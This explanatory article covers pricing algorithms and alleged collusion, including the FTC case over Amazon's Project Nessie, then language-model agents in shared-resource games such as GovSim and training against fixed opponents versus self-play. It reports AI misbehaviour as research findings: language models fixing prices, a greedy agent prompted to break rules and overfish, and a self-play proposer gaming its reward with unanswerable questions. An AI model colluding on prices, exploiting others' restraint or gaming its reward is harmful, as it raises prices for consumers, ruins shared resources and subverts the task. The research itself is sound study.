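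The figure of 2.94 is 8/e, where 8 is the monopoly margin, and no other mixture earns the second seller more against a learner that responds this way. Together the sellers take 2/e, or about 74%, of the monopoly profit. This agrees with the numerical results of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, although the constants in their theorems are smaller. They also prove that if the first seller's rule has no swap regret, the second seller can play a fixed mixture such that neither seller can gain by changing its algorithm. Deng and colleagues showed that such a rule limits manipulation of the learner, but it does not help buyers, because prices are already high in the Stackelberg outcome.

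If the first seller were forced to charge 5 for one period, the second would keep drawing prices as before, so a forced price cut would reveal nothing here. If the second seller kept undercutting, the first would learn to lower its prices. That could be seen as an implicit threat, but the first seller would be responding in its ordinary search for profit, without sacrificing any to punish its rival. A law against programmed threats would therefore not apply to it.

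Other researchers, including Hartline, Long and Zhang, have proposed measuring sellers' swap regret instead. This test would catch the second seller, which earns 294 but could earn nearly 800 by always charging slightly less than the first seller's current price. Testing only the first seller would miss the problem. In a related model, average prices must become competitive if both sellers have vanishing swap regret. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also prove that in the simplest market, where the cheaper seller serves everyone, prices become competitive if both sellers use common no-regret rules such as multiplicative weights. High prices in their model thus come from pairing a learner with a seller that anticipates its responses.

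They also cite two experiments from 2024 with language models. Lin and colleagues found that models competing on quantity divided the market between them, and Fish and colleagues found that models competing on price fixed their prices. The objection about learning speed is weaker here, because a language model is already trained. It is still unclear what keeps prices high, but researchers could test this as they would for Q-learners, by forcing one model to cut its price and watching how the other responds.

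### Project Nessie

The best-known real case is Project Nessie, a program that Amazon used to set prices. In September 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, and a group of states sued Amazon. Their complaint covers much more than Project Nessie.

According to the FTC's complaint, Amazon found in the early 2010s that some retailers reliably matched its prices on certain products, both up and down. Amazon allegedly built a tool called Nessie to identify those products, then raised their prices and kept them high, expecting rivals to follow (ABC17 News, *Amazon algorithm juiced prices, cost US consumers $1 billion*). It allegedly began using Nessie in 2014, after tests that started in 2010 (Insurance Journal, 2023). The FTC says Nessie took more than $1 billion from American shoppers, a figure that Publishers Weekly (2023) ties to Amazon's own calculations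 of its extra profit from 2016 to 2018.

The copying rival shows why such predictions would be valuable. Suppose both sellers charge 6 and earn 200 each per period. A seller that raises its price to 10 sells nothing for one period. If the rival then copies the rise, both earn 400 per period. If it doesn't, the seller returns to 6, having lost 200. If a successful rise lasts ten periods, trying one is profitable on average when the rival has more than a 10% chance of following. A seller that knows which rivals will follow can avoid failed rises. It doesn't need to threaten its rivals, and they earn more too.

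The complaint also describes a separate Amazon algorithm that behaves like the copier in the example. In the passage quoted by GeekWire, it never moves first and copies rivals' price changes "to the penny, both up and down", so that discounts bring rivals lower margins instead of more customers. In the example, undercutting to 9 earned 700 because the copier took a full period to respond. If it had matched the cut at once, the other seller would have earned 350 from the start and had no reason to undercut.

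Amazon rejects the FTC's account of Nessie. In a statement quoted in Search Engine Land's *Amazon’s ‘secret ad pricing scheme’ revealed in previously redacted documents*, its spokesman said the tool was meant to stop price matching from pushing prices so low that they were "unsustainable". He said that Amazon used it on some products for a few years, but that it did not work as intended and Amazon scrapped it several years ago.

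In both accounts, Nessie deals with rivals that match prices. The accounts differ on how high prices would have been without the tool and on whether it succeeded in raising them. A court has to estimate the competitive price, whereas researchers running a simulation can calculate it and measure the profit gain from there. Amazon allegedly switched Nessie off when outside scrutiny increased and on again afterwards, which could provide evidence. If prices on the affected products fell at Amazon and its rivals each time Nessie was switched off, and rose again after it was switched back on, that would support the FTC's case. But Amazon would have chosen the timing, so any comparison would need to allow for other differences between the periods, such as the season.

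No court has decided whether the allegations about Nessie are true. Judge John Chun let the federal claims go ahead in a ruling unsealed in October 2024 (Fortune, 2024). According to the law firm BCLP, he held that the complaint plausibly alleged that Nessie broke Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair methods of competition. At that stage a judge must assume the alleged facts are true. The legal theory is unusual because US courts generally require an agreement between rivals before they find illegal price-fixing, and following a competitor's price is not an agreement. Amazon (2024) argued in a court brief that no court had been the first to declare conduct unfair under Section 5 that was lawful under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law.

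New Jersey claimed that Nessie's prices were unconscionable under its consumer law, but Judge Chun replied that Amazon used Nessie to charge prices other stores would match, Legal Newsline reports. In March 2025, he permanently dismissed the New Jersey and Pennsylvania claims over Nessie, according to Law360. The following month, the court confirmed that the FTC could bring its case directly in federal court.

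Chun is due to hear the case without a jury from 29 March 2027. Rhodes (2026), in *Price Fixing*, reports that both sides filed their answers to each other's last major pretrial requests on 25 November 2026, with replies due on 23 December. Rhodes also gives the plaintiffs' estimate that the pricing rules Amazon imposes on merchants who sell through its site cost American consumers more than $11 billion a year. That figure is separate from the billion dollars attributed to Nessie. The trial date may still change. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that the two sides disagree over whether to keep it, after a California judge called a January start for another trial against Amazon unrealistic.

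## Overuse of a shared resource by one member of a group

When sellers avoid undercutting one another, their customers pay higher prices, whereas restraint among people who fish the same lake benefits them all, because the fish they leave will breed. But anyone who can rely on the others' restraint may be tempted to take more than a fair share. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents a simulation of this problem called GovSim, in which language models decide how much to take.

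In the fishing scenario, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month has three steps:

1. Each agent privately chooses a catch and earns $1,000 a ton. If the agents ask for more than the lake holds, the program hands out the fish at random, one ton at a time.
2. The program announces every catch, and the agents discuss it.
3. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends for good.

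A run lasts at most 12 months, but the prompt gives no end date and tells agents to maximise their long-run income. A full lake can supply 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 tons per agent. Two other scenarios apply the same arithmetic to sheep on a shared pasture and factories on a shared river.

### When overfishing pays

Suppose four of the agents always take 10 tons. The fifth is free to choose, and the table shows what several plans would earn over 12 months, in tons:

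| Fifth agent's plan | Fifth agent | Each of the others | Lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 every month | 120 | 120 | Full |
| 20 every month | about 53 | about 27 | Empty in month 3 |
| Everything the others leave in month 1 | 60 | 10 | Empty in month 1 |
| 10 for 11 months, then 60 | 170 | 120 | Empty in month 12 |

If the fifth agent takes 20 tons a month, the stock falls from 100 tons to 80 and then to 40, which is less than the 60 tons the agents request in month 3. Its total of 53 tons assumes that the agents divide the last 40 in proportion to their requests. Under GovSim's random rule, its total would be about 48. Either way, it gets less than it would by emptying the lake at once.

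The last plan is best for the fifth agent. Each ton it takes beyond its 10 from a full lake leaves two fewer tons the next month. Since the others never take more than 10, the fifth agent could have taken both of those tons itself, so it should wait until month 12 to take more than its 10. The others lose nothing during the 12 months, but nobody can fish in month 13.

If the agent doesn't know when fishing will end, its choice depends on how long it expects to continue. Emptying the lake now earns 60, while restraint earns 10 a month. Restraint is therefore better if the agent expects more than six months of fishing, counting the current one, which means each month has less than a one in six chance of being the last. The same calculation applies to an agent that cares less about later income.

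The result changes if the others can respond. Suppose all five agents are selfish and know which month is the last. In that month, each takes as much as it can and gets about a fifth of the stock. If an agent leaves a ton in the lake the month before, the ton becomes two, but the agent can expect to get only 0.4 of a ton back, so it does better to take the ton. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month, as in a prisoner's dilemma of known length, so the agents empty the lake in the first month and get 20 tons each.

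A threat can prevent early overfishing. If the others respond to any catch above 10 by catching all they can the next month, an agent that takes 20 in the first month can expect only about 16 more. The threat does not deter overfishing in the last month if the agents know it is the last.

### How language models have done

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, with five runs per scenario. Their main measure was the survival rate, the share of runs in which the resource lasted all 12 months. They also recorded how long the resource lasted, how much each agent earned, how equally the agents shared, and how many catches exceeded what it could replace.

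Most of the models emptied the lake in the first month, earning 20 tons per agent. The selfish players above would do the same, but the models had no known last month to justify it. Across all three scenarios, GPT-4o had the best survival rate, at 53%. In the fishing scenario, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo kept the lake from running out of fish in every run. GPT-4o's agents were too cautious, averaging 71 tons of a possible 120.

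Some newer models sustain a shared resource well without special help. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports that groups of four agents running GPT-5-mini or GPT-4.1-mini always kept the resource going, and each agent averaged 120 units.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) made the game harder by requiring each agent to have 7 tons a month. An agent that runs out of savings and cannot meet this need drops out permanently. Across eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, the lake lasted 12 months in 72.5% of runs, but only 52.5% of runs lasted without any agent starving. When the agents could also propose laws and vote on them, these figures rose to 85% and 75%. The increase in runs without starvation was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the number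 of comparisons.

In a harsher version, the lake gradually shrank until it could feed only four of the five agents. Only 20% of these runs lasted 12 months without laws, and 25% did with them. The agents often proposed laws to expel a member but rarely passed them. Across all the versions with voting, they approved 1.6% of such proposals when a preview named the member who would be expelled.

Elections can help too. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, added candidates who proposed fishing policies and made the regrowth rate random. Groups with elected leaders survived more than twice as long as those without leaders.

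### A greedy newcomer

Piatti and colleagues also tested whether a group could withstand a selfish new member. Four GPT-4o agents managed the resource for three months, and a fifth agent joined in the fourth month without seeing what had happened before. The researchers told it in its prompt that it wanted to expand its business, didn't care whether any fish remained in the future, and would break rules to make money.

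In a published example, the newcomer first caught 40 tons, bringing the month's total to 80. One of the others expressed concern and asked it to consider changing its strategy. The newcomer admitted it had been aggressive and offered to discuss a more balanced plan. In another run, which Piatti and colleagues plotted month by month, the newcomer also started with a large catch and then cut back.

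The combined survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, but the three scenarios had very different results:

| Scenario | Runs that survived without a newcomer | Runs that survived with a newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Fishing | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Pasture | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| River | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The whole drop therefore comes from three runs, in scenarios where most groups failed even without a newcomer. In the fishing scenario, where the group had cooperated reliably, the newcomer made catches less equal but never destroyed the stock. The comparison is also flawed because the original four agents received a new instruction too, saying they cared about their village and its people. This may have made them more restrained than the agents in the original runs.

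The river results suggest that some groups failed before the newcomer arrived. The river lasted only 3.4 months on average. This average and the spread of the agents' earnings are consistent with one run failing in month 2, one in month 3, and three in month 4, the newcomer's first. The reported inequality implies that the newcomer took 76 to 80 of the 100 available units in each of those last three runs, if the other four agents took equal amounts. It could have earned 90 by taking 10 a month for the remaining nine months, provided the others did the same.

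The damage was much greater in later experiments. When Kulshreshtha and colleagues made one of the four agents uncooperative, the survival rate fell from 100% to 20% with GPT-5-mini and to 0% with GPT-4.1-mini. The uncooperative agents followed detailed plans that were updated every month, which may have made them harder to persuade to cooperate than a newcomer with a few sentences of instruction.

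*Restitution Over Deterrence* (2026) reports that a greedy outsider emptied the lake within two or three rounds, and that social pressure generally failed to stop it, though Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 restrained the outsider somewhat through conversation alone. Letting the group vote by majority to return the offender's catch to the lake immediately was more reliable, and improved results by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four model families. Expelling the outsider or delaying the return worked less well, possibly because of how the lake regrows. If the outsider takes 60 tons and the others take 40, expulsion leaves the lake empty, whereas 60 tons returned at once can regrow to 100 by the next month.

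### Three ways to empty a lake

An empty lake could result from a short-sighted mistake, deliberate exploitation of the others' restraint, or everyone taking more because they expect the others to. Comparing an agent's earnings with what it would have earned through restraint with the same partners helps to identify a mistake. If the agent knows the end date, a skilled exploiter should wait until the last month to take too much. An agent that takes too much only because it fears the others will should stop if they are replaced with partners who always take 10, once it has learned that it can rely on them.

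Much of the evidence from the 2024 models suggests that they overused the resource by mistake. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch without a group discussion, even the best model chose a sustainable amount only about 30% of the time. The researchers also tested adding one sentence to the agents' memory, stating the largest catch each agent could take without shrinking the stock. This extended survival by an average of four months and, in the fishing scenario, raised the survival rates of Llama-3-70B and Claude-3 Haiku from 0% to 100%. Piatti and colleagues describe this as moral reasoning, in which an agent asks what would happen if everybody did the same. But the added sentence also meant that the agents didn't have to calculate the safe catch, so they may have improved because they knew the number.

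Newer models can be short-sighted too. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of a model draw electricity from a shared reserve that regrows fastest when half full. Each copy had to protect its own supply throughout a 24-round run, but the copies couldn't communicate and didn't know how long the run would last. They kept the reserve healthy when regrowth could cover their combined demand of 11 kilowatt-hours a round. When regrowth could supply at most 9.17, they effectively emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs, although they could have avoided this by cutting some of their demand. They needed at least 93% of their backup power in the second half of the run, so they were mostly harming their own later supply.

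Selfishness alone doesn't explain this. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated how selfish users would behave if each round counted for slightly less than the one before. The reserve gap in the table is the average shortfall below the half-full level, as a fraction of that level:

| Users | Reserve gap |
|---|---|
| Selfish, next round counts 95% as much | 0 |
| Selfish, next round counts 90% as much | 0.582 |
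| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.576 |

A weight of 95% is equivalent to expecting the game to last 20 rounds, and a weight of 90% to expecting 10. The models therefore behaved as if they expected a much shorter game than the one they played. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues caution that limited planning, a poor understanding of regrowth or a failure to coordinate could each produce the same pattern. Asking for more reasoning reduced Gemini's gap to 0.102 but did not help the other two models.

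Telling an agent to be greedy doesn't guarantee that it will exploit the others skilfully either. One plan in Kulshreshtha and colleagues' paper called for taking 25 units a month until nothing was left, with an expected gain of 145. If the other three agents always took 10, the stock would run out in the fourth month and the greedy agent would earn less than 90, compared with 120 if it had also taken 10 a month. An agent that understood the game would have appeared cooperative until near the end.

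Some of their other uncooperative agents behaved as the third explanation describes. A "panic buying" agent takes too much early in case others do. In one example of a "punishment" plan, the agent takes no more than 8 units a month until someone else exceeds that amount, then takes 40 every month. Like retaliation after an accidental defection, this can cause lasting losses after a single lapse, but here the punishment also hurts agents who did nothing wrong.

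Overuse can also develop gradually while every agent is learning. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, trained agents to gather apples that regrow faster where more remain nearby. An agent training alone learned to leave enough for regrowth. Agents training in a group did well at first, while they still moved almost at random. After about 900 episodes, they had become so good at finding apples that they stripped the area of them. At the lowest point, they gathered less than half as many per episode as at the start. The harvest later recovered as they learned to use a beam that temporarily removed rivals, which left fewer agents picking at once.

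The lone agent's success suggests that the learning method can discover restraint when it benefits the agent. No single greedy member caused the group's collapse. Others could take whatever an agent left, so each agent had less reason to hold back. Freezing all but one agent at the lowest point would test this explanation. If the remaining learner kept taking as much as it could, overuse would be its best response to the others.

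## Language models trained against a fixed opponent

The language models in the fishing experiments did not learn from the game, because their weights never changed. Developers can train a language model by rewarding it for winning games, and must then choose its opponent. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared training against a fixed model with self-play. They wanted to know whether winning at games would also make a model better at mathematics and science questions.

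In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on three zero-sum games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a negotiation game about trading goods. On each turn the model writes out its reasoning and then its move. It receives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and REINFORCE adjusts the probability of everything the model wrote during the game. In self-play, one network plays both sides. For comparison, they also trained the model on Kuhn poker against two fixed opponents, Mistral Small 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite.

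### What the win rates show

| Training step | Trained against Gemini: wins against Gemini | Self-play: wins against its own version from 16 steps earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

Liu and colleagues say that the rise to 62.5% indicates "exploitation rather than continued learning". The win rates cannot show this, because a model that is getting better at poker in general should also win more often against a fixed opponent.

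For example, they tested their self-play model against Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fixed model it had not trained against. Its average win rate over the three games rose from 12.5% before training to 66.7% at step 384. This rise looks much like the one in the table, but the model could not have learned this opponent's patterns of play during training.

Some of the rise may not come from better strategy. In Kuhn poker, a program that chose its moves at random won 31.3% of games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, while the untrained language model won 21.5%. The model's self-play games lasted an average of 1.69 moves before training and 7.63 after 128 steps, so the untrained model probably ended many games with an illegal or unreadable move. Learning to make legal moves could explain much of the early improvement against Flash-Lite. The sample may also be small, since all three win rates against Flash-Lite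 are multiples of one eighth. If 62.5% means 10 wins in 16 games, the true rate could plausibly be between 39% and 82%.

The steady 50% win rate in self-play is no more informative. A model that has stopped learning wins half its games against its earlier self, and one that improves slowly wins only slightly more than half. Winning 51.7% of games means odds of about 1.07 to 1. If every version had this advantage over the one 16 steps earlier, and the odds multiplied, the version at step 384 would beat the untrained model about 84% of the time. But a model that cycles through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, could also keep a slight edge over each recent version and end up no better than it began.

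### Measurements that would decide

Testing the Gemini-trained model against unfamiliar opponents would show how much of its skill is general. If it mainly learned Gemini's habits, it should do much worse against other players of similar strength. An equilibrium player's win rate against Gemini would also be a useful baseline, because such a player can win well over half its games against a weak opponent without exploiting that opponent's habits.

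Exploitability, the amount a best response would earn against the model, would show whether training had made the model easier to beat. In a single hand of Kuhn poker, each player can face only six situations, so a researcher could calculate exploitability by sampling the model's moves in each. An increase alongside a higher win rate against Gemini would be strong evidence of exploitation, while a decrease would mean the model had been learning to play well. Liu and colleagues' version of the game appears to let players remember earlier hands, which creates many more situations to sample. Training a new opponent against a frozen copy of the model, as the Go researchers did with KataGo, would still give a lower bound on its exploitability.

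The paper's main evidence is instead about transfer to eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge:

| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| Kuhn poker against Mistral | 29.6 |
| Kuhn poker against Gemini | 33.4 |
| Imitating a larger model's winning games of Kuhn poker | 37.4 |
| Kuhn poker in self-play | 43.4 |
| All three games in self-play | 44.5 |

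The ten-point gap between Gemini training and self-play on the same game is a strong argument for self-play. It shows that the model learned fewer generally useful skills against Gemini, but not that it was exploiting Gemini, since skill at poker need not carry over to algebra. The Gemini-trained model's average also includes large changes in both directions, from 42.4 to 29.8 on a mathematics contest and from 47.2 to 55.5 on a test covering many subjects. The untrained model had worked examples in its prompt and the trained ones did not, so comparisons between the trained models are more reliable than comparisons with the untrained one.

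The poorer transfer may also come from a weaker learning signal. In self-play, every decided game has a winner and a loser to learn from. A model that loses every game to Gemini gets the same reward whatever it does, so it can't learn from the reward which moves were better.

### Two more fixed-opponent experiments

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, trained Qwen3-4B on one game at a time, through self-play or against a fixed expert program, and then tested it on six games. Two of these were versions of Hanabi, a card game in which the players cooperate. In the others, the test opponent was a strong search program or an equilibrium player. The table gives normalised scores, averaged over the two seats where Yuan and colleagues report them separately:

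| Test game | Tic-tac-toe, self-play | Tic-tac-toe, fixed expert | Kuhn poker, self-play | Kuhn poker, fixed expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 53.7 | 65.0 | 47.7 | 0 |
| Connect Four | 22.8 | 13.0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Kuhn poker | 38.8 | 46.0 | 50.8 | 45.9 |
| Leduc poker | 43.0 | 41.5 | 63.0 | 0 |
| Mini Hanabi | 50.5 | 34.9 | 45.0 | 0 |
| Simple Hanabi | 29.8 | 12.2 | 29.4 | 0 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that models trained against a fixed opponent overfit. Their tic-tac-toe results partly support this. Training against an expert produced a model that was better at tic-tac-toe but worse at Connect Four and Hanabi. However, the same model was also better at Kuhn poker and about as good at Leduc poker.

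The Kuhn poker results need another explanation, because the model trained against an expert was worse even at Kuhn poker. If that expert was an equilibrium player, it had no weaknesses to exploit and would have taught the model little about bluffing, since several ways of bluffing and calling earn the same against equilibrium play. Yuan and colleagues call the zeros on the other five games "strategic mode collapse". A score of exactly zero, even in a cooperative game, suggests that the model no longer made legal moves outside poker, though someone would have to read its answers to confirm this.

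Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Search Self-play*, have clearer evidence of overfitting, because they tracked both the training reward and performance on outside tests. One language model plays two roles. As proposer, it receives an answer, searches for facts about it and writes a question. As solver, it has to find the answer with a search engine. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, and the proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate. Lu and colleagues also froze each role in turn, and compared average scores on seven question-answering tests:

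| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 41.5 |
| Solver only | 44.2 |
| Proposer only | 41.7 |
| Both | 49.5 |

When only the solver learned, its training reward quickly levelled off near 0.9, while its accuracy on two outside tests rose and then fell. A high training score with falling outside scores is good evidence of overfitting, and SPIRAL's win rates do not include such a comparison. When both roles learned, the solver's reward eventually dipped, which Lu and colleagues attribute to harder questions, but its outside accuracy held up. Training reward was therefore a poor guide to skill in both runs.

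An adapting opponent may not fully explain the better result. On one set of ordinary search questions, training only the proposer raised the score from 44.2 to 52.4, while training only the solver raised it to 45.2. Writing questions is evidently good practice at searching, and full self-play includes practice at both writing and answering them. To separate the effects, a researcher could record the questions from a full run and train a new solver on them in random order.

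Self-play also let the proposer win by writing unanswerable questions. Lu and colleagues therefore had the solver first answer each question from the documents the proposer had found, mixed with four unrelated ones, and discarded any question the solver got wrong. Without this check, the average score on the simpler tests was 49.5 instead of 60.0.

### Models that stopped reasoning

SPIRAL also had a training failure, which Liu and colleagues call "thinking collapse". When they trained the model without one part of their method, its written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its answers contained little more than the word "bet". This happened between steps 100 and 200, and the model's mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

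The missing part was a separate baseline for each seat in each game. Plain REINFORCE makes everything the model wrote in a won game more likely and everything it wrote in a lost game less likely. But results also depend on the seat. By the end of normal training, the first player was winning 62.4% of self-play games. Liu and colleagues' method keeps a running average, b, of the rewards R for each seat in each game,

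new b = 0.95 × old b + 0.05 × R,

and trains on R − b instead of R. If b is −0.25 for the second player, a win counts as 1.25 and a loss as −0.75. For the first player, with b at 0.25, a win counts as 0.75 and a loss as −1.25.

Subtracting a baseline makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction. Liu and colleagues argue that without the baseline, random swings pushed the model towards answering with no reasoning. A model that gives nearly the same short answer every time has few alternatives to learn from, so it can get stuck there. The size of the updates fits this account, since it spiked erratically and then fell to nearly zero after step 200.

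A single baseline for both seats would not have helped much, because their rewards cancel out. Still, the overall difference between seats looks small for such a large effect, since subtracting 0.25 reduces the average squared reward only from 1 to about 0.94. The difference may be larger within individual games than in the average of all three. Leaving out separate averages for each seat can also do harm without making a model useless. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the model trained on Kuhn poker without them scored only slightly lower at Kuhn poker (47.5 instead of 50.8) but much lower at Leduc poker (28.6 instead of 63.0).

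The same network played both seats and no opponent profited when it stopped reasoning, so thinking collapse is not exploitation. The model was not cycling between strategies either, because it never started reasoning again. Self-play may still have contributed, since an opponent that keeps changing makes rewards noisier. Training the model without baselines against a frozen copy of itself would test this. If the reasoning still disappeared, the failure would not require two learners.

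### Leagues of opponents

A developer who wants an agent to find weaknesses without becoming narrow can train it against many opponents, some of them specialists. The best-known example is AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that training against a mixture of all past strategies, which is meant to prevent cycling, did not produce strong enough agents. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe a league with three kinds of agent:

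- **Main agents** try to beat everyone. They play one another and stored past players, and meet the players who beat them most often more frequently.
- **Main exploiters** play only the current main agents and look for their weaknesses.
- **League exploiters** play past players from the whole league and look for weaknesses that many of them share.

The exploiters can be narrow, like the adversaries trained against KataGo. The developers periodically reset the exploiters to a version trained on human games so that they find different weaknesses.

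After 44 days, the league had produced almost 900 players, and AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of ranked human players. Over time, the main exploiters did worse against the main agents, while the main agents did better against test opponents not used in training. Vinyals and colleagues calculated an equilibrium mixture of all the league's players and found that it gave little weight to old ones, which is evidence against cycling. But AlphaStar played people online under anonymous accounts, so its ranking does not show how well it would do against someone who could study it over many games.

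Leagues also take a lot of computation and time. AlphaStar trained 12 agents in parallel, and *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that using three types of agent greatly increases the computation. *TStarBot-X* (2020), which rebuilt the league with fewer resources, reports that a single period of exploiter training took more than 10 days.

Cost aside, a league's strength depends on who is in it. Ananda Kumar (2026), in *ALPHA-KITTEN*, trained small neural networks to play Exploding Kittens, a card game with hidden hands and a lot of luck. The league contained copies of the learner from earlier in training, along with fixed opponents such as a random player, a rule-based program and agents trained by other methods. It had no exploiters. Two otherwise identical training recipes differed in one setting, which in one of them reserved at least 40% of opponent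 choices, on average, for the fixed opponents:

| | No minimum | 40% minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Two language models' average score against the agents | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Agents' wins against the random player | 89.7% | 93.9% |
| Agents' wins against the rule-based program | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| Agents' average rank among the 20 best trained agents | 14.0 | 17.7 |

More practice against fixed opponents thus improved results against outsiders but worsened them against other trained agents. The random player and the rule-based program were also training opponents, so the language models are the better test of general skill. Their score halved, whereas overfitting would be expected to raise it. Variety may explain the contrast with SPIRAL and MARSHAL, since this league had 30 fixed opponents instead of one and its agents also kept playing their own past versions.

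Ananda Kumar describes the setting as a trade-off. The evidence that the trade-off is necessary is weak, because each recipe used only one random seed and the ranks come from five agents without the minimum and three with it. The best agent in the final tournament came from a third recipe without the minimum. It beat all 19 rivals and won 92.2% of its games against the language models, well within the margin of error of the highest figure for any agent, 92.8%.

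The league did not produce a clear order of strength either. Among the top 20 agents in an earlier tournament, 15% of all groups of three beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. If coin tosses had decided the results, 25% of groups would be expected to form circles, and many of these agents were nearly equal, so chance probably accounts for some of the circles. However, in 26 of the 190 pairings, the lower-rated agent clearly won.
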